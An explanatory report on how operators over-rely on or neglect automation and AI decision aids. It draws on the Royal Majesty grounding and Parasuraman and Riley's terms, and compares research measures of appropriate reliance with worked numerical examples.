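# Overreliance on AI recommendations in safety-critical work: how misuse and disuse are explained

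## What do overreliance, misuse, disuse and abuse mean?

Overreliance on automation means relying on a machine more than its reliability, the stakes and the effort of checking it justify. It matters most in safety-critical work, where an operator (a pilot, a ship's officer, a plant operator or a clinician) remains responsible for a task that a machine carries out or advises on. Operators also make the opposite mistake of ignoring or switching off systems that would have helped them. Engineering psychologists have studied both failures since at least the early 1980s, at first with autopilots, alarms and plant controllers, and more recently with AI systems that recommend a diagnosis or an action.

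*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people depend on machines or refuse to, illustrates misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned. It illustrates disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Both examples concern conventional automation, not AI.

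### The ship and the paper mills

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is the official account of the first case, published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS satellite receiver. Fifty-two minutes into the voyage, the receiver's antenna cable began to separate from its connector, and within another twenty minutes the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. As designed, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current.

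Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect this change, so it kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite fixes. Wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-south-west while the map on the bridge showed it on its track. At 10:25 on the evening of 10 June, the ship ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers believed they were. No one was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

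Lee and See say the drift lasted 24 hours. The NTSB says the crew missed the error for "more than 34 hours". It seems to be counting from the departure, since the signal was first lost about thirty-three and a half hours before the grounding. Under the ship's rota, each of the three watch officers stood watch three times in that period.

The bridge had a loud alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed from the GPS receiver's by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also working by dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they continued to match as the ship drifted. The receiver's own warnings were weak. It chirped like a wristwatch for one second, then showed the letters SOL and DR on a three-inch-high display in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The installer had left the receiver's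 external alarm switch unconnected. All the officers testified that they had not seen the letters, although they apparently read coordinates from that display every hour to plot on the chart.

Earlier, when something blocked the GPS antenna's view of the satellites, the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually went off. Neither happened on the way to Boston, so the officers probably assumed that all was well.

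On the last evening, what could be seen from the bridge stopped matching the map. The chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, so he relied on the map. The target was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but he told the ship's master that he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights high up on the port side, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The NTSB concludes that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

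The paper mill example is less clear-cut. Lee and See give it one sentence, drawn from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book on workplaces that had introduced computers, including three paper mills. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, describes how pulp-mill operators who used to check the pulp at first hand now had to monitor it through a computer. The work became cleaner and safer, but some operators came to depend on a machine they did not trust, while others learned to rely on it completely. A more hostile review, *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, adds that the workers wondered what the symbols on their screens really meant and what pressing a button really did, and that they made do with closed-circuit television of the floors they used to walk.

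The same kind of workplace therefore produced both failures. The distrust also looks less irrational than "rejected" suggests, because operators used to judge whether a reading was right through direct contact with the pulp, and computerisation had taken that contact away.

### Decision aids and the work of supervising them

A decision aid is a system, with or without AI, that alerts an operator to a condition or recommends a judgment or an action. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* was an alerting aid, while software that proposes a drug dose is a recommending aid. An autopilot goes further and carries out the action itself. Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, so the term covers all of these systems.

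When an alarm sounds, the operator is supposed to respond, and researchers call that response compliance. When it is silent, the operator carries on with other work, assuming that nothing is wrong. That assumption is only as reliable as the alarm's ability to detect the problem, which depends on the threshold someone has set and on what the alarm measures. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm compared two positions, and officers could set it to sound when they differed by anywhere from 10 to 990 metres. No setting would have helped on this voyage, because the two positions had stopped being independent.

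A recommendation gives the operator a conclusion instead of a signal to investigate. The operator can follow it, reject it or test it against other evidence, but testing it takes time that the aid was often supposed to save.

Supervising automation is itself a job. On the *Royal Majesty*, according to the NTSB, it meant checking that the automated equipment was working and that the ship was on its track. Bainbridge (1983), writing on process plants, adds the duty that makes the job hard: designers expect a human operator to take over from automatic control when conditions become abnormal. The supervisor therefore has to follow the process itself, know what state the automation is in, and check its output against an independent source.

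The comparison is easy to get wrong. The master of the *Royal Majesty* had his officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they used coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which uses signals from radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer testified that he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS, so it could help him only if he already knew that the GPS had failed. The chief officer said that he had compared the two receivers at five and six o'clock on the last evening and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error that had grown to some 17 miles by the time of the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking.

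### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. By trust they mean a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. People can trust a machine in this sense as well as another person. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output, or lack of output, determine what one does. The officers probably did trust the GPS too much, as people often say, but the ship ran onto the shoal because of what they did and failed to do.

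They distinguish the attitude from the act because trust is not the only thing that affects whether an operator uses a machine. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the task by hand also affect the choice. If a researcher measured trust by counting how often people used the machine, the effects of all these influences would be mistaken for trust. Lee and See build a longer model of how trust develops and guides reliance.

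People sometimes also rely on systems they do not trust. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, an early paper from her fieldwork, describes a data analyst at a large bank who had little or no trust in the central data system that supplied most of her information. She could not do her job without it, so she used it but kept parallel records and reworked most of the calculations by hand. Her reports took almost twice as long as they should have. Her work was not safety-critical, but the pulp-mill operators likewise had to rely on a system they trusted little in order to do their jobs.

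People can also rely on automation a little or a lot, and automation can have many modes. The bank analyst, for example, relied on the system for her raw numbers but hardly at all for her results. Lee and See treat reliance as a choice between engaging and disengaging a system, but they say they do this to keep the discussion manageable.

### Omission and commission errors

Reliance on a decision aid can produce two kinds of error. The first, an omission error, is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. The NTSB cites the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Romulus, Michigan, in August 1987, when the crew tried to take off in the wrong configuration. They had apparently relied on an onboard warning system instead of checking the position of the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. In a control room, an operator might let a tank overflow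 because its high-level alarm has failed and he has stopped reading the gauge. In a clinic, a doctor might prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously because the prescribing software showed no warning.

A commission error is acting on a system's wrong recommendation. Suppose a cockpit system wrongly reports an engine fire and calls for a shutdown, and the pilot shuts down the engine although its other instruments all read normal. Or a diagnostic program in a control room identifies the wrong pump as faulty, and the operator stops it. A doctor makes the same kind of error by ordering the dose that the software recommends when the patient's weight, recorded in the notes, makes that dose far too high. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for people who work on patient safety, describes how clinicians may come to doubt their own instincts and accept inaccurate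 information from a machine.

An operator avoids omission errors by looking for trouble without a prompt. To avoid commission errors, the operator must be willing to weigh other evidence against an explicit instruction. Real accidents do not always fit neatly into one category. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers took the silence of the position alarm as proof that the GPS was working properly, which is an omission error. The chief officer also accepted a false position from the map and identified a buoy based on it. That is much closer to a commission error, although a map does not strictly recommend anything.

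### Parasuraman and Riley's four terms

Researchers who describe misuse, disuse and abuse of automation take the terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Riley, a researcher at Honeywell. The paper divides the subject into use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

*Use* means operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Switching a system off is therefore part of use, and it is not an error when the operator has good grounds for it. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence the decision, but Parasuraman and Riley think it is difficult to predict who will use which systems because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

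*Misuse* is operators' overreliance on automation, which can lead them to monitor a system badly or bias their decisions. *Disuse* is operators' neglect or underuse of automation. "Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" gives false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

One possible example of disuse comes from a bank that Zuboff studied. Technologists there had installed a system to do routine credit calculations for twenty analysts. Six months later none of the analysts had used it, and one asked why a machine should be allowed to do the thinking. The technologists thought the system would free the analysts from drudgery, while the analysts thought it encroached on the part of the job that needed a brain. Calling this disuse assumes that the system would have improved the analysts' work, and the term always involves a judgment of this kind about the value of the neglected system.

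*Abuse* is committed by designers and managers rather than operators. It occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator's role then tends to become a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever engineers could not automate.

Parasuraman and Riley hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. It can lead to misuse when the operator is left to monitor automation but can't easily see what it is doing. Parasuraman and Riley list the salience of the automation's state indicators among the factors that affect how well people monitor. On the *Royal Majesty*, many separate decisions made monitoring harder. The maker of the GPS receiver programmed it to flag its data as invalid when it lost the satellites. The maker of the autopilot had expected a failed receiver to send blank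 data or an unchanging position, and did not program the autopilot to read the flag. The installer put the receiver where an officer at the console could hardly see or hear its warnings. The owner bought none of the classroom or simulator training that the autopilot's maker offered, and the second officer learned the system from manuals, from watching colleagues and from using it under their supervision, in routine conditions where it worked.

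The NTSB does not speak of abuse, but its findings resemble Parasuraman and Riley's argument. It lists the officers' overreliance, the company's failure to train them, and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures as probable causes. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, the NTSB asked for initial and recurrent formal training and a review of watchkeeping practice. Bad design makes misuse more likely but not inevitable, and the NTSB did not excuse the officers. Any of them could have compared the two receivers, and the second officer lied to the master about the buoy.

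False alarms lead to disuse. Setting any alarm to miss fewer events makes it give more false alerts. Parasuraman and Riley say designers often choose this balance without considering the base rate, which is how often the condition to be detected occurs. When the condition is rare, most alerts will be false even if the alarm is sensitive, and operators learn to ignore it or turn it off.

Something similar also happened on the *Royal Majesty*. The officers normally set the ship's depth alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. In port that setting would have made it sound continually, so crews turned it down to zero. Investigators found it still at zero after the grounding. At three metres, it would have sounded several times as the ship crossed shallow ground, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before it ran aground. Somebody had silenced the alarm for a good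 reason and it was never reset, which is different from rejecting it at sea. On the same voyage, the officers relied too heavily on another alarm a few feet away.

### Three meanings of misuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) equated misuse with overreliance, and that usage has lasted. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) call operators' under-use of automated aids disuse and their overreliance on them misuse. Lee and See cite Parasuraman and Riley's paper but describe misuse differently, as the failures that occur when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately".

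Both descriptions fit the officers' conduct on the *Royal Majesty*. The position alarm could expose a faulty GPS only if the two positions it compared came from different sources. The officers relied on the alarm after that assumption had failed, and the NTSB thinks they probably did not know of the limitation. In other cases, only one description fits. A nurse who once uses a monitor designed for adults on a small child, but watches the child closely throughout, violates an assumption without relying much on the monitor. A pilot who knows exactly when a warning system fails, and skips the manual check to save a minute, relies on the system too much, but not inadvertently.

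Lee and See's wording has the advantage of referring to the conditions under which the system works, which an investigator can look up. Judging overreliance requires a standard for how much reliance is too much, and researchers disagree about that standard. Overreliance is still the broader idea, because it also covers operators who know they shouldn't rely on the system but do so anyway. Most research on operators uses "misuse" to mean overreliance.

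In AI policy, "misuse" usually means using an AI system maliciously, for example to commit fraud or attack a computer network. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not misuse automation in this sense, since they were only trying to reach Boston. The two kinds of misuse need different remedies. Limits on who may use a system, or on what it will do for them, can hinder a criminal, but they don't help a well-meaning operator who has stopped checking. Abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense doesn't imply malice either, and a designer or manager can commit it with good intentions and all the required certificates.

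A ship's depth alarm can illustrate all four terms. The cases in the table are invented, though the third borrows from the *Royal Majesty*.

| Term | Who | What happens with the depth alarm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Watch officer | Sets the alarm to three metres on leaving port, still reads the depth and the chart, and slows the ship when the alarm sounds | The alarm adds a safeguard to the officer's own checks |
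| Misuse | Watch officer | Stops reading the depth because the alarm is silent, and does not know that its sensor has failed | An omission error: the ship enters shallow water and nobody reacts |
| Disuse | Watch officer | Turns the alarm to zero to stop the noise in harbour and leaves it there at sea | The alarm works but cannot warn anyone |
| Abuse | Designer or manager | Installs an alarm that sounds continually in harbour, drops depth readings from the officers' routine, and provides neither training nor a reminder to reset it | Some officers silence the alarm (disuse); others rely on it alone (misuse) |

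## How can one tell whether reliance is excessive?

Judging whether reliance is excessive requires a standard for how much is appropriate. Researchers and investigators use three, which often lead to different judgments of the same decision. Under the outcome test, operators over-rely whenever they accept advice that turns out to be wrong. Under the process test, they over-rely if they don't check the advice enough, regardless of the outcome. Under the expected-value test, they over-rely only if checking the advice, or deciding without it, would have been the better choice given what they could have known at the time.

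### Three verdicts on one decision

Experiments on AI advice often use the outcome test, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can count how often people accept wrong advice. Fok and Weld object in their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that this makes the judgment depend on whether the advice happened to be right. They call this standard outcome-graded reliance and propose strategy-graded reliance instead, under which a person relies appropriately by deferring to the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person would.

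A person can make far fewer errors by always following automation and still be overreliant by the outcome test. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from Wang and colleagues (2008) in which automation is right 99% of the time and a person alone is right 50% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, someone who always follows the automation will make about 10 errors instead of 500. But that person also accepts every piece of wrong advice, which is the highest possible level of overreliance on the outcome test.

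Always following the automation is the best policy here only if nobody can tell which ten answers are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern, from systematic ones, which a person can learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, the person should always follow either the automation or their own judgment, whichever does better on average. If the software regularly misreads one type of scan, a doctor who knows this can do better than either the software or her own unaided judgment.

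The three tests can give conflicting results in almost any combination, as the invented cases below illustrate. Suppose a hospital's software recommends drug doses, and the hospital requires doctors to recalculate every dose from the patient's weight.

| What the doctor does | Outcome test | Process test | Expected-value test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a mild painkiller without recalculating; the dose is slightly too high | Fails | Fails | Passes: such errors are rare and minor, and checking takes time from other patients |
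| Orders a dangerous heart drug without recalculating; the dose is right | Passes | Fails | Fails: a short check was worth making |
| Recalculates the heart drug and gets the same dose; someone had mistyped the weight, and the dose is wrong | Fails | Passes | Passes, if nothing suggested that the weight was wrong |
| Recalculates the painkiller while an emergency waits; the dose is right | Passes | Passes | Fails, but for relying too little |

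The process test removes luck from the verdict, but the result depends on who wrote the standard. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted the ship's position every hour. That was enough checking under their master's rule but not under the NTSB's standard, which called for an independent source.

The expected-value test is the hardest to apply because operators rarely have the estimates of probabilities and losses it requires. But it is the only one of the three that directly accounts for the stakes and the time and effort of checking, which are both part of the definition of overreliance.

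### When is a check worth its cost?

The expected-value test gives a rule for a single piece of advice. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong and *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice. A check takes time or effort worth *c* and has a chance *d* of exposing the error if the advice is wrong. Checks can also mislead, so let *f* be the chance that checking causes the operator to reject correct advice, and *M* the loss from doing so. *L*, *M* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as dollars.

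An operator who accepts the advice unchecked has an expected loss of *p·L*. One who checks pays *c* whatever happens. If the advice is wrong, the check still misses the error with probability 1 − *d*, which leaves an expected loss of *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L*. If the advice is right, wrongly rejecting it adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*)·*f·M*. Checking is therefore better when

*c* + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M* < *p·L*

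Subtracting *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* from both sides gives the rule: check when

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M*

The left side is the loss the check is expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss from carrying it out, including the harm it does when the advice was right.

Suppose that a check exposes 80% of errors (*d* = 0.8), following wrong advice costs 1,000, a check costs 5, and 2% of checks on right advice lead the operator to reject it, at a loss of 100. If the advice is wrong once in 100 times, checking prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 and costs 5 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 100 = 6.98, so the operator should check, though only just. If the advice is wrong once in 1,000 times, the benefit falls to 0.8 while the cost is still about 7, so the operator should not check. But if following wrong advice costs 100,000 in this second case, the benefit rises to 80 and the operator should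 check, even though the aid's reliability has not changed.

High reliability alone therefore does not justify leaving advice unchecked. With these figures, checking breaks even at an error rate of about 1 in 115 when wrong advice causes a loss of 1,000, and about 1 in 11,400 when the loss is 100,000.

The value of *d* matters as much as the stakes. In the first example, a check that exposed only half of the errors would prevent an expected loss of 5 and cost 6.98, so it would not be worth making. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* relied on the failed receiver itself, so *d* was close to zero and plotting more often would not have helped. A glance at the Loran-C receiver would have taken little effort and had a high *d*.

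The weak point of the rule is *p*, the aid's error rate, which is hard to estimate from experience. An aid that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 uses without an error, and an operator who sees such a run may feel that it never fails. To be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 11,400, the operator would need some 34,000 uses without an error. Where the stakes are high, personal experience can hardly ever show that an aid is reliable enough to leave unchecked, so the evidence has to come from testing or from records kept across many users.

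*p* also varies from case to case, because it should be the chance of error given everything the operator can already see. When a lookout reports red lights where the map shows open sea, *p* should reflect that report and not just the average failure rate of GPS receivers.

Whether reliance is excessive also depends on whose losses are counted. The operator spends his own time and effort on checking, while patients or passengers bear most of the loss from wrong advice. If he weighs only his own losses, he will check less often than he should. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people weigh effort against benefit and are less prone to overreliance when a right answer matters a good deal to them.

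### The case for looking rarely

The rule concerns one recommendation at a time. In much supervisory work, though, the automation runs for hours and the operator has to choose how often to check it. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that it can be rational to check reliable automation rarely, because an operator usually has several things to watch, and each check of a system that hardly ever fails takes attention from something more likely to go wrong. Even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher must establish how often the operator should have checked and show that the operator checked less often than that.

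An example invented for this report shows that an operator can miss a failure for hours without relying too much on automation. Suppose that an automated controller fails on average once in 1,000 hours, each hour of unnoticed failure costs $1,000, and each check costs $5. If the operator checks every *T* hours, checking costs $5/*T* per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so failures cost (1/1,000) × $1,000 × *T*/2, or $*T*/2, per hour. The total is lowest when *T* is the square root of 10, about 3.2 hours. An operator who keeps to this schedule will notice a failure within an hour of its start only about a third of the time. An investigator who knows only that a failure went unnoticed for two hours might call the operator complacent, even though the operator was following the best schedule.

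If the controller were 100 times more reliable, the best interval between checks would rise tenfold, to about 32 hours. Operators should therefore check more reliable automation less often, but the frequency of checks should fall more slowly than the failure rate. As long as failures are possible and harmful, the best interval is finite, so this argument does not justify an operator who has stopped checking altogether.

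The calculation also needs a failure rate, and well-made systems fail too rarely for operators to learn that rate on the job. It assumes that damage accumulates steadily, which is wrong for a ship that sails safely for a day and a half and then hits a shoal. Checks must also reveal the failure, which the officers' hourly readings of the GPS display on the *Royal Majesty* did not.

The argument is strong as a criticism of the evidence, though. An experiment in which people miss a failure can show overreliance as judged by the outcome, but it cannot show that they monitored too little unless the experimenter can say how much monitoring was enough. Some later process-control experiments partly met this requirement by comparing the number of checks operators made with the number needed to verify the advice.

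### Does an aid have to be right 70% of the time?

Another possible standard is the minimum reliability an aid needs before anyone should use it. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled results from earlier experiments and estimated that when an aid is less than about 70% reliable, people do no better with it than without it, or do worse. The experiments tested conventional diagnostic automation, such as alerts, not present-day AI.

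The 70% figure often quoted as a threshold had a standard error of 14 percentage points, which gives a conventional 95% interval of about 43% to 97%. That range includes aids that are wrong more often than right and aids that hardly ever fail, so the figure cannot be used to decide whether any particular aid is good enough.

There are also reasons to doubt that a single threshold exists. An aid that is right 65% of the time can help someone who is right 55% of the time, but will harm someone who is right 95% of the time and defers to it. The aid's value also depends on whether the user can recognise its errors. If an aid answered a yes-or-no question wrongly nine times in ten, a user who knew this could do the opposite and be right nine times in ten. For alarms, a single reliability figure also does not show the balance between misses and false alerts.

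An experiment on AI advice by Schemmer and colleagues offers some counter-evidence, though its task involved no danger. They asked 199 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a machine-learning model. The model was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked 16 reviews, half genuine and half fake, so that it judged only half of each kind correctly. Its advice on these 16 therefore carried no information about which were fake.

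By the 70% rule, such advice should have done harm. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% among people who received only the model's verdict. It rose from 53.9% to 56.3% in a second group, who also saw which words had influenced the model. The researchers found no significant change in either group. The participants were already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose, so the result does not refute Wickens and Dixon. But it shows that a poor aid can do little damage if people largely ignore it.

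### Measuring appropriate reliance

Asking people whether they rely on a system is the easiest way to find out, but their answers may only roughly match their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about their reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that behavior. Even a perfect record of how often people follow advice would not show whether the advice they followed was right.

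Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure excessive reliance from behaviour and found no agreement on how to do it. Ten used the outcome test, which the reviewers call the traditional view. Under this test, accepting wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Another ten used a pair of ratios, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues, that take account of what people thought before they saw the advice. The other two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. It uses odds ratios instead of proportions, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

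The same act can have three names, depending on the framework. Replacing one's own wrong answer with the AI's right one is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

To compare the measures, suppose a plant operator judges whether each of 100 pumps is faulty or sound. He writes down his answer, sees an AI system's answer, and then gives a final one. His first answers are right for 70 pumps, and the AI's are right for 80.

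| Operator's first answer | AI's answer | Pumps | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | Keeps his answer |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | Switches to the AI's answer on 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Switches to the AI's answer on 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps his answer |

His final answers are right for 78 pumps, more than he gets right alone but fewer than the AI gets right alone. On the outcome test, his overreliance is 55%, because he accepted the AI's advice on 11 of the 20 pumps where it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that counts only right answers changed to wrong ones, as a share of all initial disagreements. By that formula, his overreliance is 3 out of 34, or 9%. Comparing overreliance figures from two papers therefore requires checking their denominators first.

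A deeper fault of the traditional measure is that people can improve their score without getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. If an AI is right three times out of four and people follow it 4 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their score gains 3 points from the right advice and loses 1 from the wrong advice. It rises by 2 points overall, although their ability to tell good advice from bad has not changed.

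#### Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues try to isolate that ability by looking only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was right keeps to that answer against wrong advice. The pump operator scores 11 out of 22, or 50%, on relative AI reliance, and 9 out of 12, or 75%, on relative self-reliance. (The formula for relative self-reliance in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review has the same numerator and denominator, so it would always give 100%. It is presumably a misprint.)

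Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach a perfect 100% on both ratios. They use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. The pump operator does not meet this standard, since 78 is less than 80.

The two ratios have to be read together. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will score 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. For anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, the two always add up to 100%. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw no explanations scored 29.6% and 71.9%, a total of 101.5%. They switched in 29.6% of the cases where the advice was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching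 rates look much more like a general reluctance to change answers.

The group that saw explanations did better, scoring 38.9% and 69.5%, a total of 108.3%. This suggests some ability to tell the difference. However, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05).

The ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Among the pumps, this excludes the 8 that both got wrong. In safety-critical work, such cases can be the most dangerous, because the AI's agreement gives the operator even less reason to recheck a mistaken judgment. The ratios also weight all errors equally, so missing a crack in a reactor's cooling pipe counts the same as replacing a sound pipe.

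#### Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic measure

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closest to the expected-value test in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, where they point out a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who analyse such results by the outcome test often find that most of the losses come from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance. The pump operator's results also support both conclusions, because he does worse than the AI alone, yet half of his 22 errors come from accepting its wrong advice.

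They solve this by comparing the operator with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how that information relates to the truth, and can choose only between the operator's first answer and the AI's. They define the reliance level as the chance of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ. An operator over-relies if his level is above the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is below.

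Suppose that 14 of the 34 disputed pumps are of an old type, and that the AI judges 4 of these correctly and the operator 10. The AI judges 18 of the other 20 correctly. The ideal decision-maker follows the operator on the old pumps and the AI on the rest, and so judges 28 of the 34 correctly. Adding the 58 pumps that both judged correctly gives a score of 86. The baseline is the AI's score alone, which is 80, so combining the two could add at most 6 correct judgments.

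The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on 20 of the 34 disputed pumps (59%), but the operator followed it on 14 (41%). On this measure he relied on the AI too little, even though he accepted 55% of its wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI on only 14 disputed pumps would choose them all from the newer type and judge 81.2 pumps correctly on average. The operator loses 4.8 correct judgments by relying too little (86 minus 81.2) and another 3.2 by following the AI on the wrong pumps (81.2 minus 78). Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the possible gain, here 6, to compare different experiments.

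Distinguishing the two losses matters because they have different remedies. Telling the operator that the AI is right 80% of the time might eliminate the reliance loss, while telling him that it does badly on old pumps would address the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues concede that a measure aimed at one will probably affect the other.

They reanalysed three published experiments with lay participants, and in each the split changed how the results could be interpreted. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as themselves. The participants relied on it too much, as the original researchers had suspected, but this worsened their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In Lai and Tan's experiment (2019)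 on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing by consulting the participants as well. Such an experiment cannot show people and AI doing better together than the AI does alone, however well people use the advice.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to a first answer seems to have changed how they used the advice, so asking for one may alter the reliance that researchers are trying to measure. This matters for the whole field because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed include this step, and both Schemmer and colleagues'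 ratios and Guo and colleagues' measure depend on it.

Guo and colleagues' measure can account for stakes, since the researcher can set a heavier penalty for a missed fault than for a false alarm. But the ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard, because it is based on the full results of the experiment, which show where the AI tends to fail. An operator in his first week could not know this. The main analyses raise the standard further by treating each case's particulars as if they revealed the right answer, which exaggerates how much better people could have done. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions. The measure also covers only choices between two answers, whereas a doctor who has one dose in mind and sees another on the screen can order something in between.

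The score has no term for *c*, so the ideal decision-maker also studies every case without spending any time or effort. An operator who skips a check because it would take more time than it is worth therefore appears to have made an error. The measure can show how much better decisions could be if people used all the information in front of them, but not whether using it was worth the effort.

None of these measures works well for omission errors. When an alarm does not sound, the officer on watch has received no recommendation and has not recorded an initial answer, so there is no disagreement to count.

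## How does trust lead operators to rely on a system or reject it?

Operators tend to rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves, if circumstances allow. In Lee and See's 2004 model, operators form beliefs from information about the system, and those beliefs form their trust in it. Trust then shapes their intention to rely on the system, and circumstances determine whether they act on that intention. Lee and See took this order from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who trace behaviour to intentions, intentions to attitudes, and attitudes to beliefs. The evidence for the model comes from studies of conventional automation, most of it simulated, and from research on trust between people.

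### From information to reliance

Operators learn about a system partly from its display and partly from other people. False alarms tend to make people slower to respond to warnings, but Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect, even though the alarm itself had not improved.

Operators turn their beliefs about a system into trust partly by reasoning about its record and partly by judging what category it belongs to. For example, an officer may trust a receiver because it is an approved model. Feelings also affect trust, and Lee and See think feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. They quote a boiler operator from Zuboff's fieldwork who used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound, and felt uncomfortable away from the sights and smells.

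Trust combines with workload, effort, self-confidence and perceived risk to shape an operator's intention to rely on a system. Operators sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. Lack of time or a mistake in setting up the system can then keep an operator from acting on the intention to rely on it.

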